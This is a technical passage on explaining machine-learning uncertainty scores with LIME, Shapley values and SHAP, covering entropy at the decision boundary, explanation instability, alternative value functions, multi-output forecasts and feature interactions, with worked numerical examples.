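
| Logit $z$ | Probability $p$ | Entropy $H$ (nats) | Slope of $p$ | Slope of $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 0.197 | −0.197 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.191 | 0.045 | −0.136 |

The entropy peaks at $z = 0$, so its slope there is zero for every feature, however large the feature's weight $w_j$ in the model. The slope is steepest at about $z = \pm 1.5$, where the model is moderately confident.

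*Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proved that when LIME explains a linear function of table columns, its average weights are proportional to the function's coefficients. Entropy is not linear, but symmetry determines LIME's weights at the boundary, where $z = 0$. If LIME samples symmetrically around a point on the boundary, each sample has a mirror image at the same distance on the opposite side, with the sign of $z$ reversed. Entropy is the same for $z$ and $-z$, so the two samples' contributions to the weights cancel. Apart from sampling noise, every weight and $R^2$ are therefore zero at any kernel width.

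A user would see a high uncertainty score, a list of tiny weights and a very poor fit. LIME's estimate for the input would also be too low. If $z$ follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 among the weighted copies, the fit is a flat line at about 0.60, while the actual entropy is 0.69. The user would be wrong to conclude that no feature matters, or to interpret the ranking, which is only sampling noise. Any smooth score has zero slope at its peak, so the same problem affects other scores, including the disagreement between ensemble members.

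LIME's default settings often break the symmetry of entropy around $z = 0$, but the resulting weights can describe inputs other than the one being explained. If most of the training data lie at negative $z$, then in a sample centred on the average row, entropy will mostly rise as $z$ rises towards zero. A feature that increases $z$ then gets a positive weight, even though it has no such effect at the boundary.

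This may be the real reason for the weight of −0.04 for being male. A logistic regression has no separate term for how much rearrest varies among men, and its certainty depends only on $z$. If being male raises $z$, it should make the model less certain about someone with a negative $z$ and more certain about someone it already expects to be rearrested, as it presumably did for a man with 21 prior offences. The negative weight could therefore come from copies with short records rather than copies that resemble this man.

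For text and images, LIME perturbs the copies only by removing words or patches, so the sample is one-sided and the weights need not be zero. They can still cancel out when two conflicting words produce the uncertainty.

The simplest way to get more from a blank explanation is to run LIME on the probability as well, since the probability's slope is steepest at the boundary. Large weights with opposite signs then identify features that push the probability in opposite directions. Sorting numerical columns into bins can also help. If a bin covers values of $z$ from −1 to 1, entropy is at least 0.58 inside it and lower outside it, so LIME gives membership of the bin a positive weight even though the slope at the centre is zero. Binning does not solve the problem when two extreme values offset each other.

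Another option is to measure the effect of a large change instead of a slope. If a feature contributes 2 to the logit of an input at $z = 0$, removing it moves the logit to −2 and lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.37. Widening the kernel would not have the same effect, because positive and negative changes still cancel out in a wider symmetric sample.

LIME's settings can also produce a blank explanation. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) ran LIME on class probabilities with 128 copies and a penalty that pushes weak weights to zero. After normalization, 86 of the 150 explanations were zero everywhere. Refitting without the penalty and with more copies is a way to tell the two causes apart. If the weights stay near zero and the score is near its maximum, the flat slope is the more likely cause.

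### How much LIME explanations vary

*Green LIME* (2025) describes instability as the most frequent criticism of LIME. Most measurements of instability come from explanations of predictions, but LIME uses the same sampling and fitting steps to explain an uncertainty score. Schiller and colleagues measure the repeatability of uncertainty attributions directly by comparing runs with different seeds.

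Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 20 times on one case from a breast-cancer dataset, with 1,000 perturbed copies of the case per run. They measured the overlap between two runs as the number of features both selected, divided by the number that at least one selected. The average overlap was 0.61 for the top feature, 1.0 for the top two and 0.59 for the top five. All runs chose the same two leading features but sometimes ranked them differently. For a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs (25 measurements at 24 times), the overlap was only 0.17 to 0.37.

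Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to choose the number of copies. As LIME selects each feature, their method tests whether the leading candidate would still beat the runner-up in a new sample. If $n$ copies give a p-value $p_n$ above the chosen threshold $\alpha$, the method draws about

$$n' = n\left(\frac{q_\alpha}{q_{p_n}}\right)^2$$

copies instead, where $q_a$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $a$. With a threshold of 0.05, a p-value of 0.20 from 1,000 copies means that about 3,800 are necessary. This raised the overlap to at least 0.85 for the cancer case, with a limit of 10,000 copies, and to at least 0.78 for the sepsis model, with a limit of 100,000. The limit matters when two features are equally important, because no sample size will then separate them reliably.

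Even with 5,000 copies, LIME's explanations vary somewhat between runs. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people using 12 features. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP had an advantage in this comparison because it evaluated the model on 60,000 inputs (1,500 feature combinations with 40 background rows each). The three most important features were usually the same in both LIME runs, so the variation matters less to a user who only wants a shortlist than to one who relies on the exact weights.

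Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, offer a way to choose $K$. They ran each method 50 times on each of 50 inputs in four datasets and counted how many of the top features had clearly separate distributions of weights. With a random forest, SHAP's count was at least as high as LIME's for 74% to 100% of inputs, depending on the dataset. Listing features beyond this count suggests an order that another run might reverse.

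More copies reduce sampling noise but do not determine how wide the neighbourhood should be. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proved that the weights from the default method for tables converge to fixed values as the sample grows. Those values still depend on the settings, and they can contain misleading artefacts for models that divide the data into regions, as decision trees do. *Explaining the Explainer* showed that changing one setting can make an important feature disappear from the explanation.

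Kopper, in *LIME and Neighborhood*, gives an example with a wavy relationship between one feature and the output. At one point the local slope is about −4.5. LIME recovers it with a kernel width of 0.08, but with a width of 2 the average slope is +0.64. Kopper recommends the smallest width that gives stable weights. In a dataset on bicycle hire, however, the explanations for many inputs were unstable until the kernel was so wide that they described the model as a whole.

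The distance at which LIME samples has a similar effect. One test in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* used artificial data in which different features mattered in different regions. LIME often selected the features that separated the regions instead of those that mattered within them. For one point where this happened with a random forest, making the sampling range ten times smaller brought out the correct local features. But very small neighbourhoods can make LIME unstable. *GLIME* (2023) traces much of LIME's instability on images to the default width of 0.25, which gives many copies so little weight that the results converge slowly.

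A result that is stable under one sampling scheme may not hold under another. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that standard LIME selected the same top features on every run in six of twelve tests. Changing how LIME sampled and repaired its copies lowered the average overlap from 1.0 to 0.575. Analysts should therefore vary the kernel width as well as the seed, for example by trying half and twice the default width. They should not treat a weight that changes sign between widths as a finding about the input.

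A low $R^2$ is a reason to distrust LIME's weights, but a high $R^2$ is not enough to accept them, because they can still be unstable. In Patel's experiment the median $R^2$ was 0.545, and 20.3% of the fits were below 0.5. The median hardly changed when Patel replaced exact ages with coarse bins, even in the case where LIME's weight for age changed by more than three times its usual variation between runs. Kopper adds that a very narrow kernel can produce an excellent $R^2$ because LIME then fits little more than the original input.

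The amount of variation also depends on the input. Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, measured it for 1,000 points in each of two datasets. Explanations were almost identical on every run for some points and varied considerably for others. In about 94% of cases, explanations varied less at a point than at the nearest point on the decision boundary. Variation also increased with model complexity. A two-label classifier is least certain at its decision boundary, so the inputs that most need explaining are likely to require the most copies and seeds. For entropy, the slope is also closest to zero at these inputs.

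## Applying Shapley values and SHAP to an uncertainty score

At inputs where entropy peaks and LIME's weights vanish, Shapley values can still identify the features responsible. By the efficiency axiom, the Shapley values add up to the difference between the score for the input and the score with no features known, so they cannot all be zero if those two scores differ. Suppose a logistic model has two independent features, each of which adds either +2 or −2 to the logit with equal probability. For an input where one feature adds +2 and the other adds −2, the logit is 0 and the entropy is 0.693 nats. With no features known, the score is the average entropy over all inputs, which is 0.392 because half of them have a logit of +4 or −4 and an entropy of 0.090. Each feature's Shapley value is half of the difference between the two scores, or 0.151.

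This result depends on the baseline. If removing a feature sets its contribution to the logit to zero, an input with no features also has a logit of 0 and an entropy of 0.693. Both Shapley values are then zero.

### Two value functions for entropy

Watson and colleagues define two value functions for entropy. In both, $x_S$ stands for the values of the known features $S$, and $Y$ for the outcome.

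- The subset entropy, $v_H(S) = H(Y \mid x_S)$, is the entropy of the outcome given only the known features.
- The averaged entropy, $v_{H^*}(S) = \mathbb{E}[H(Y \mid X) \mid x_S]$, is the entropy of the model's prediction from a complete input, averaged over the possible values of the unknown features.

Suppose one word of a review is unknown and is equally likely to be either of two words. The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 with one word and 0.05 with the other. The entropy is 0.199 in both cases, so the averaged entropy is also 0.199. The average probability is 0.5, so the subset entropy is 0.693. The difference, 0.495, is the information that the unknown word would provide about the label. The same calculation splits an ensemble's entropy, with ensemble members in place of completed inputs.

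Ordinary SHAP software computes the averaged entropy. The user passes it a function that returns the entropy of a complete input, and the software fills in the missing features many times and averages the resulting entropies. If it ignores correlations between features when filling them in, it averages over the wrong distribution. Computing the subset entropy of a classifier would require averaging the probabilities before taking the entropy. This is harder for continuous outcomes, because there is rarely a simple formula for the entropy of a mixture of many predicted distributions. Koenen and colleagues use the averaged entropy for this reason, though they write it as $v_H$, the symbol Watson and colleagues use for the subset entropy.

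The Shapley values for the subset entropy add up to $H(Y \mid x) - H(Y)$, the entropy for this input minus the entropy of the outcome with no features known. For the averaged entropy, they add up to $H(Y \mid x) - H(Y \mid X)$, the entropy for this input minus the average entropy over all inputs.

The subset entropy and the averaged entropy can give the same feature very different attributions. Let $X$ be a fair coin toss and let $Y$ always equal $X$. With the subset entropy, $X$ gets −0.693, because learning $X$ removes all uncertainty about $Y$. With the averaged entropy, it gets 0, because the model is equally certain about every input. The subset entropy is therefore suited to finding which features have reduced the uncertainty about the outcome, and the averaged entropy to explaining why the model is more uncertain about this input than usual.

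The choice of entropy also affects how to interpret a zero. Watson and colleagues proved that if adding a feature to a given subset leaves the subset entropy unchanged at every input, the outcome is independent of that feature given the subset. The coin example shows that this result does not hold for the averaged entropy, which they used in all their experiments. Even with the subset entropy, a zero at a single input can be a coincidence. If learning a feature raises the probability of "positive" from 0.4 to 0.6, the entropy remains 0.673.

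### Explaining the loss instead

An older option, LossSHAP, attributes the model's loss on one example. Its value function is $-\log p(y \mid x_S)$, where $y$ is the true label, so it can only explain labeled examples. In TreeSHAP, this is the "log_loss" setting, and according to the SHAP documentation, the resulting values add up to the loss for each sample.

The subset entropy is the average of the loss over the possible labels, weighted by their probabilities given $x_S$. Weighting by their probabilities given the complete input instead gives the expected loss, also called the cross-entropy. The Shapley values of the expected loss add up to minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $p(Y \mid x)$ from $p(Y)$.

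An example from Watson and colleagues shows how much this difference matters. A feature $X$ equals 1 for 80% of inputs. The probability of a positive label is 0.75 when $X = 1$ and 0.5 when $X = 0$, so it is 0.7 overall. Since $X$ is the only feature, its attribution equals the whole sum.

| Value function | Needs the true label? | Value of $X$ when $X = 0$ | Value of $X$ when $X = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
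| Subset entropy | No | +0.082 | −0.049 |
| Averaged entropy | No | +0.105 | −0.026 |
| Loss, positive label | Yes | +0.336 | −0.069 |
| Loss, negative label | Yes | −0.511 | +0.182 |
| Expected loss | No | −0.087 | −0.006 |

Learning that $X = 0$ makes the prediction less certain, so both entropy values are positive. But it also makes the prediction more accurate, because the correct probability for these inputs is 0.5, not 0.7, so the expected loss falls. Removing a feature that increases uncertainty therefore does not necessarily improve the model.

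Watson and colleagues note that labels in online advertising arrive too late for LossSHAP, since someone who sees an advertisement today may not buy until next week. Entropy can be computed immediately, but unlike the loss, it can be low when the prediction is wrong.

### A case with an exact answer

In the earlier example, $X$ and $Z$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and $Y$ is normal with mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$. SHAP applied to the mean gives $Z$ nothing. With the averaged entropy, we can work out both Shapley values exactly. The entropy of a normal distribution with standard deviation $z$ is

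$$H(Y \mid x, z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e z^2) = 1.419 + \log z.$$

The average of $\log Z$ between 0 and 1 is −1, which gives the value of every subset:

- With neither feature known, the averaged entropy is 1.419 − 1 = 0.419.
- With only $X$ known, it is still 0.419.
- With only $Z$ known, it is $1.419 + \log z$.
- With both known, it is again $1.419 + \log z$.

Adding $X$ never changes the value, so the Shapley value of $X$ is 0. Adding $Z$ changes the value by $\log z + 1$ whether $Z$ is added before or after $X$, so the Shapley value of $Z$ is $\log z + 1$. This is 0.895 nats at $z = 0.9$ and −1.303 nats at $z = 0.1$.

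The entropy is −0.884 at $z = 0.1$. For a continuous outcome, entropy can be negative, and it depends on the units. Measuring $Y$ in centimetres instead of metres adds $\log 100$ to every value in the list, but the Shapley values stay the same because they are averages of differences between those values.

The sign of an attribution can depend on which measure of spread we explain. The table gives the Shapley value of $Z$ for three such measures.

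| $z$ | Standard deviation, $z - \tfrac{1}{2}$ | Variance, $z^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}$ | Entropy, $\log z + 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.400 | −0.323 | −1.303 |
| 0.4 | −0.100 | −0.173 | +0.084 |
| 0.9 | +0.400 | +0.477 | +0.895 |

At $z = 0.4$, the standard deviation is below average but the entropy is above average, because very small values of $Z$ greatly lower the average of $\log Z$. All three answers are correct for their own score, so a chart that labels $Z$ as "increasing uncertainty" should state the score and the average used for comparison.

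With the subset entropy, $X$ would get a negative value at every point instead of zero, because learning $X$ narrows the range of possible outcomes whether or not $Z$ is known.

### The Friedman benchmark

In practice nobody knows the true standard deviation, so a model has to estimate it. Watson and colleagues tested whether the attributions survive this step with a modified version of the Friedman benchmark, a standard test for nonlinear regression. They drew ten features uniformly between 0 and 1 and used the function

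$$g(a,b,c,d,e) = 10\sin(\pi ab) + 20(c - 0.5)^2 + 10d + 5e.$$

The mean of the outcome was $g(X_6,\dots,X_{10})$. The standard deviation was $g(X_1,\dots,X_5)$ plus some noise, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An accurate attribution of the mean should therefore give the first five features almost nothing, and an accurate attribution of the variance should give the last five almost nothing. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two groups, but the formulas and the figure caption agree with the description here.)

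The researchers trained a model with 100 boosted trees on 2,000 samples to predict the outcome. They then trained a second model to predict the logarithm of the first model's squared errors, and applied TreeSHAP to both. On 1,000 test samples, the Shapley values of the irrelevant features clustered around zero in each model.

The script that Facebook Research released makes the task easier by training the second model on the true variance. The line that would train it on residuals is disabled. If the published results came from this version, they show that TreeSHAP can find the right features once a model has learned the variance well, but they don't show that residuals are enough to learn it.

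Watson and colleagues also showed how to draw a general conclusion about a feature from its Shapley values for individual inputs. They used a form of conformal inference, which sets limits for a new value based on the ranks of past ones.

1. Split the data in half, and train the model on one half.
2. Compute the feature's Shapley value for every input in the other half, and sort the values.
3. For a 90% interval, take the values about 5% and 95% of the way up the list. With 1,000 values, these are the 50th and the 951st.

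If the new input comes from the same distribution as the others, its Shapley value is equally likely to have any of the 1,001 possible ranks, so it falls inside the interval with probability 901/1,001, or 90.01%. (The theorem as printed rounds the lower rank up to 51, which gives 89.9%.) In the Friedman test, actual coverage was between 89.5% and 90.4% for all ten features in both models.

| Feature | Role | 90% interval, mean model | 90% interval, variance model |
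|---|---|---|---|
| $X_3$ | Variance | −0.070 to 0.091 | −0.227 to 0.302 |
| $X_4$ | Variance | −0.094 to 0.096 | −0.477 to 1.025 |
| $X_8$ | Mean | −1.279 to 2.293 | −0.047 to 0.051 |
| $X_9$ | Mean | −4.588 to 4.134 | −0.052 to 0.129 |

These intervals describe how much a feature's attribution varies across inputs, not how precisely SHAP has estimated it for any one input. Watson and colleagues suggest checking whether an interval contains zero, but every interval in their results does, including those of the most important features. This is expected because a feature that raises the variance above average for some inputs usually lowers it for others. An interval's width is more informative. In the mean model, the narrowest interval for a relevant feature is 13 times as wide as the widest for an irrelevant one, but in the variance model it is only about three times as wide, so the two groups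 are harder to separate.

A feature with a narrow interval around zero could still matter a great deal for the 10% of inputs outside the interval. The method also requires features that mean the same thing in every input, which rules out individual pixels.

### Computing the values in practice

KernelSHAP works with any uncertainty score. One explanation takes a model run for every combination of feature subset, background row (an example that supplies values for the missing features) and ensemble member. With 1,500 subsets, 40 background rows and 10 members, that is 600,000 runs.

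Most of the approximation error comes from sampling the subsets. Watson and colleagues calculate that, with 40 features, the smallest and largest subsets carry half of the total weight but make up just over 0.1% of all subsets. That is still more than 500 million subsets, and reaching 90% of the weight would take over half of all subsets, so sampling is unavoidable. They used paired sampling, which evaluates each sampled subset together with its complement (the features left out of it) and reduces the variance of the estimate.

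The second source of error is the way the software fills in missing features. Watson and colleagues compared several methods on simulated data with four correlated features, where they could calculate the true Shapley values. Most methods approached the true values as the sample grew, and none was consistently the best. Methods that took correlations into account tended to do better when the features were correlated.

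TreeSHAP avoids sampling subsets of features, but it is exact only for outputs that are sums of values stored in the trees' leaves. The total entropy of a random forest is not such a sum, because it is the entropy of the trees' average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the entropies of each tree's own prediction, so replacing the label probabilities in every leaf with their entropy lets TreeSHAP attribute it exactly. This works only if the leaves contain a mixture of labels, because the aleatoric part is zero everywhere when trees are grown until every leaf is pure.

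If TreeSHAP draws missing values from a background dataset, its running time grows in proportion to the number of rows in that dataset. The SHAP documentation recommends using 100 to 1,000 rows.

TreeSHAP can be applied to any uncertainty score through a second model. One computes the score for many inputs, trains a tree model to predict it from the same features, and runs TreeSHAP on that model. The Facebook Research script does this for several classifiers, using 20 boosted trees for the classifier and another 20 to predict its entropy. The Shapley values are exact for the second model, which only approximates the score. For a given input, these values and the average prediction add up to the second model's prediction, so comparing that total with the actual score shows the approximation error. The script trains the second model on the classifier's training examples, but held-out inputs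 are better because a classifier is usually too confident about examples it was trained on.

The script's entropy formula for the altered data in the distribution-shift experiments also needs correcting before reuse, because it multiplies both logarithms by the probability of the same label. For a probability of 0.9, it returns 2.17. The correct entropy is 0.33, and the maximum for two labels is 0.69.

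For regression, the second model usually learns from the logarithm of the squared residuals, which is very noisy. If the errors are normal, the logarithm of a single squared residual varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 2.2, whereas doubling the true standard deviation of the outcome shifts that expected value by only 1.4. The second model therefore needs many examples to learn how the variance depends on the features. The entropy of a normal distribution is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so Shapley values for the log variance are twice those for the entropy.

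The alternative is to train one neural network to output both a mean and a variance, and then run KernelSHAP on the variance. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues compared this with the second-model approach in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*. They simulated 41,500 samples with 75 features, 70 affecting the mean and five affecting the noise. KernelSHAP on the network's variance ranked the five noise features at the top and gave them 54% of the total attribution for randomly chosen inputs. The second model, boosted trees trained on residuals, consistently found only three of the five and gave all five together about 10%, compared with the 7% they would have received if attribution were spread evenly over the 75 features.

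This comparison changes the type of model as well as the method, so it does not show that residuals alone explain the result. The amount of data does seem to matter. Iversen and colleagues also added five artificial noise features to three real datasets. With the original number of training rows, the second-model approach found fewer of the noise features than KernelSHAP on all three datasets. When the researchers repeated every row 50 times with fresh noise and used a more complicated noise pattern, the second-model approach matched KernelSHAP on two of the datasets.

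Training a network to predict a variance can be unstable. Iversen and colleagues first trained theirs to minimize the squared error alone, and then switched to a loss that includes the variance:

$$\sum_i \left[\log \sigma^2(x_i) + \frac{(y_i - \mu(x_i))^2}{\sigma^2(x_i)}\right].$$

An existing regression network can be extended in the same way by giving its last layer a second output.

**DeepSHAP** requires a neural network that outputs the uncertainty score, so the network's final step has to compute the entropy. Watson and colleagues did this for images of handwritten digits, with 50 dropout runs inside the network. DeepSHAP's linear approximation is less accurate for entropy, which rises and then falls as the probability increases. Comparing its attributions for a few inputs with those from KernelSHAP, run with a large number of subsets, would show how much error this adds.

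The Facebook Research code gets the epistemic part by subtracting the aleatoric part from the total, but it calculates the two from separate sets of dropout runs. The difference therefore includes sampling noise and can be negative. Using the same runs for both avoids this.

### Forecasts with several outputs

A weather model may predict the temperatures at noon and 1 p.m. together. The obvious way to explain its uncertainty is to calculate Shapley values for each hour separately. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* that this is the only way to satisfy all four Shapley axioms for a list of outputs, so a feature's value for one output cannot depend on any other output.

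Attributing the uncertainty of each output separately misses any feature that changes only how the outputs depend on each other. Suppose the noon and 1 p.m. temperatures each have a standard deviation of 1, and the feature "wind" determines their correlation, which is 0 on half of all days and 0.9 on the other half. Wind does not affect the entropy of either temperature, so its attribution is zero for both. But when the correlation is 0.9, knowing the noon temperature makes the 1 p.m. temperature much easier to predict.

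Koenen and colleagues solve this by explaining a different number. They define three kinds of entropy for the outputs $Y_1, \dots, Y_T$ and average each over the unknown features, as before.

| Kind | Entropy | In the wind example, with a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | $H(Y_t \mid x)$ for each output | Wind gets 0 for noon and 0 for 1 p.m. |
| Sequential | $H(Y_t \mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{t-1}, x)$ for each output | Wind gets 0 for noon and −0.415 for 1 p.m. |
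| Joint | $H(Y_1,\dots,Y_T \mid x)$ for the whole forecast | Wind gets −0.415 |

The joint entropy is a single number, so the theorem allows it to reflect the dependence. For two normal outputs with a standard deviation of 1, it equals $2.838 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. On a day when the correlation is 0.9, the last term is −0.830. Its average over all days is −0.415, so the wind's attribution on that day is −0.830 + 0.415 = −0.415.

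The sequential entropies always add up to the joint entropy. By linearity, their Shapley values add up to those of the joint entropy, so we can see where in the forecast a feature has its effect. However, the result depends on the order of the outputs. If we put 1 p.m. first, the −0.415 moves to noon. Forecasts have a natural order in time, but a list of medical test results may not have one.

Subtracting a feature's joint value from the sum of its marginal values gives its effect on the total correlation, a measure of how strongly the outputs depend on each other. For the wind, this effect is 0 − (−0.415) = +0.415.

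Risk can rise even when joint entropy falls. When the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, the joint entropy falls, but the standard deviation of the sum of the two temperatures rises from 1.41 to 1.95. The joint attribution would therefore mislead an energy company that cares about total demand over several hours. The company should explain the variance of the total instead.

Koenen and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated forecast with four outputs and four features. A feature that affected only the mean received zero attribution for all three kinds of entropy. Another, which affected only the correlations, received zero for every marginal entropy but made the largest negative contribution to the sequential entropies.

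They then trained a model to predict bicycle hire in eight two-hour blocks of the day. On one weekend day, the 6 a.m. temperature reduced the uncertainty of the whole forecast while greatly increasing the dependence between blocks. Over the test set, whether a day was a working day strongly affected the predicted number of rentals but had little effect on the joint uncertainty. The reverse was true for morning temperature and humidity. The correct attributions for this dataset are unknown, so the results describe what the model learned, not necessarily how bicycle hire works.

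The amount of computation depends on how the model represents its forecast. If it outputs a normal distribution, as the bicycle model did, all three entropies can be calculated directly from the covariance matrix. If it only generates sample forecasts, the entropies have to be estimated from the samples. For a test on electricity demand, Koenen and colleagues combined 87 inputs into six groups and gave each group one Shapley value, which left only 64 subsets to evaluate. With 25 background examples per subset and 1,000 sample forecasts for each example, one explanation still took about 1.6 million sample forecasts.

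In that test, they compared DeepAR, a neural network trained on the electricity data, with Chronos, a general forecasting model not trained on it. The two were about equally accurate, but dependence between outputs made up a larger share of the attributions for Chronos. The size of the difference is uncertain, because two ways of estimating the entropy gave very different results for Chronos. One assumed that the outputs depend on each other as they would in a normal distribution, which may be wrong for this model. The other used distances between neighbouring samples, which becomes unreliable with many outputs.

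## Uncertainty that comes from combinations of features

Two features can make a model confident when either appears alone but uncertain when both appear together. An attribution that gives each feature a single number cannot show this effect separately, and with Shapley values the effect can vanish completely.

### Two words that cancel out

Suppose a sentiment model adds 2 to the logit for "great", subtracts 2 for "boring" and ignores every other word. A review contains both words, and each can be kept or deleted, which gives four versions to consider.

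| Version | Logit | Probability of "positive" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| Only "great" | +2 | 0.881 | 0.365 |
| Only "boring" | −2 | 0.119 | 0.365 |
| Neither word | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |

Deleting either word cuts the entropy almost in half, so the conflict between them is clearly the cause of the uncertainty. Yet the Shapley value of each word is exactly zero. Adding "great" to a text with neither word lowers the entropy by 0.328, while adding it to a text that contains "boring" raises the entropy by 0.328, and these changes average to zero. Any attribution that satisfies the Shapley axioms must give this result, because the entropy is the same with both words as with neither, and the two words have equal effects.

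The cancellation occurs even without an exact tie. If "boring" subtracts only 1.5, the entropy of the full review is 0.663, and the Shapley values are −0.070 for "great" and +0.040 for "boring". Both values are small, and the negative value for "great" suggests that the word makes the model more certain, although deleting it would lower the entropy from 0.663 to 0.475.

LIME's coefficients depend on the kernel. With weights of 1 for the full review, 0.5 for each version with one word and 0.25 for the version with neither, LIME gives each word a coefficient of +0.109. The sign is right, but $R^2$ is only 0.20. With equal weights, both coefficients are zero. As the kernel narrows, each approaches +0.328, which is the effect of deleting one word. The sum of these two coefficients implies that deleting both words would lower the entropy by 0.656, but the entropy would not change.

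SHAP applied to the logit gives +2 for "great" and −2 for "boring", which makes the conflict between the two words obvious. These values don't measure how much of the entropy comes from the conflict, and the conflict is this clear only because the model computes the logit by adding a separate contribution from each word.

### Giving the pair its own number

An interaction term measures the joint effect of two features directly. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, define it for features $i$ and $j$, when the features in a set $T$ are already present, as

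$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T).$$

For the two words, this is 0.693 − 0.365 − 0.365 + 0.693 = 0.656. If a text has other features, the Shapley interaction index averages the term over the possible sets $T$.

The interaction also explains the zero Shapley values. Each word alone lowers the entropy by 0.328, and the interaction between the two words raises it by 0.656. A word's Shapley value is its own effect plus half of the interaction, or −0.328 + 0.328 = 0.

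Muschalik and colleagues interpret a positive interaction term as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. With entropy, the sign alone does not show whether two features conflict. Two words that each add 1 to the logit have an interaction of −0.106, but two that each add 2 have an interaction of +0.053, even though they also support the same label. The first strong word leaves little entropy for the second to remove. It is therefore best to read the interaction alongside the logit attributions, and to call it a conflict only if the attributions have opposite signs.

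The number of feature pairs is a practical obstacle. The IMDB reviews that Chen and colleagues used average 231 words, and a review of that length has 26,565 pairs. An exact calculation requires evaluating every subset of words, as it does for Shapley values. Grouping the words into at most 16 phrases limits the number of subsets to 65,536, the most for which Muschalik and colleagues precomputed exact answers in their benchmarks. Their Python package, shapiq, can also estimate interactions by sampling. It accepts any value function and includes a benchmark for explaining uncertainty.

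*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) explains a language model's uncertainty using pairs of text spans. Its method, CLUE, gives the model a claim and two passages of evidence, and computes the entropy over three labels (supports, refutes and neutral). It then uses the model's attention weights to find linked spans in different parts of the input. A second language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated, and the first model writes an explanation based on the three highest-scoring pairs.

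To test the explanations, Sun and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the inputs. A faithful explanation should mention an inserted word more often when that word changes the entropy a lot. With ordinary prompting, the correlation between mentions and entropy change was negative for all six combinations of model and dataset, between −0.03 and −0.13. With CLUE it rose to at most 0.102, which is still weak. One likely reason is that CLUE selects spans for their importance to the answer, without checking whether deleting a pair would change the entropy.

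### Following the uncertainty word by word

Another way to avoid the cancellation is to add the words in only one order. Andersen, Schöner and Maalej (2020), in *Word-Level Uncertainty Estimation for Black-Box Text Classifiers using RNNs*, trained an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and updates an internal state after each. They ran it repeatedly with dropout switched on and measured the variance in its predictions after every word. A word's contribution is the change it causes:

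$$U(\text{word } i) = U(\text{first } i \text{ words}) - U(\text{first } i-1 \text{ words}).$$

Unlike a Shapley value, this method uses only the reading order. If the score is entropy and "great" comes before "boring" in the review, "great" gets −0.328 and "boring" gets +0.328. If "boring" comes first, the values swap. The method therefore locates the point in the text where the conflict begins, but it always attributes the added uncertainty to the later word.

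Andersen and colleagues joined a negative review of 140 words to a positive one of 239 words, and the predictive uncertainty began to rise where the sentiment changed. In another review, "excellent" lowered the uncertainty and a later "unfortunately" raised it. Across the dataset, rare words tended to add uncertainty and common words to reduce it. Andersen and colleagues also split the variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts, which behaved similarly, although the epistemic part was smaller overall.

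Andersen and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and they did not test whether deleting the highlighted words would make the model more certain. The method suits models that process text from left to right. BERT processes all the words at once, so it would have to run separately on a truncated review for each word.

### Words that count against the predicted label

The simplest remedy is to attribute the uncertainty to the words that count against the predicted label, as Chen and colleagues did with the review of the western. They tested this method on BERT and RoBERTa, using film reviews, Wikipedia comments (toxic or not) and tweets by US senators (Democratic or Republican).

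They calibrated each model by temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant. For RoBERTa on film reviews, this reduced the expected calibration error from 6.4% to 2.5%. They then used two methods to score the words in 1,000 test examples per dataset. Leave-one-out deletes one word and records how far the probability of the predicted label falls. Sampling Shapley averages a word's effect over 200 random subsets of the other words.

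Deleting the words that counted most against the predicted label (ten from each film review, five from each comment or tweet) raised that label's average probability. Some increase is almost guaranteed, because leave-one-out selects words whose individual deletion raises the probability. Sampling Shapley, which considers words in combination, did better overall than leave-one-out, and this difference is more interesting than the increase itself.

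Chen and colleagues also looked at which words appeared most often in the explanations. "Great" was typical of words supporting a positive label and also of words counting against a negative one. "Bad" showed the reverse pattern. We would expect this if much of the uncertainty comes from reviews that contain evidence for both labels. Chen and colleagues also suggest that negations such as "not" and "no" cause uncertainty without being used for predictions. Their list for RoBERTa weakens this claim, since "no" is among the ten words most typical of support for a negative label.

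In a study with crowd workers, 71% wanted to see the uncertain words as well as the words that supported the label. Workers also guessed the predicted label from the supporting words and judged whether deleting the uncertain words would raise the model's probability. They were more accurate on the deletion question in nine of twelve comparisons, and the three exceptions all involved tweets. Chen and colleagues conclude that people understand the uncertainty explanations better, but the right answer to the deletion question is nearly always "yes", so a worker could score well without understanding the explanation.

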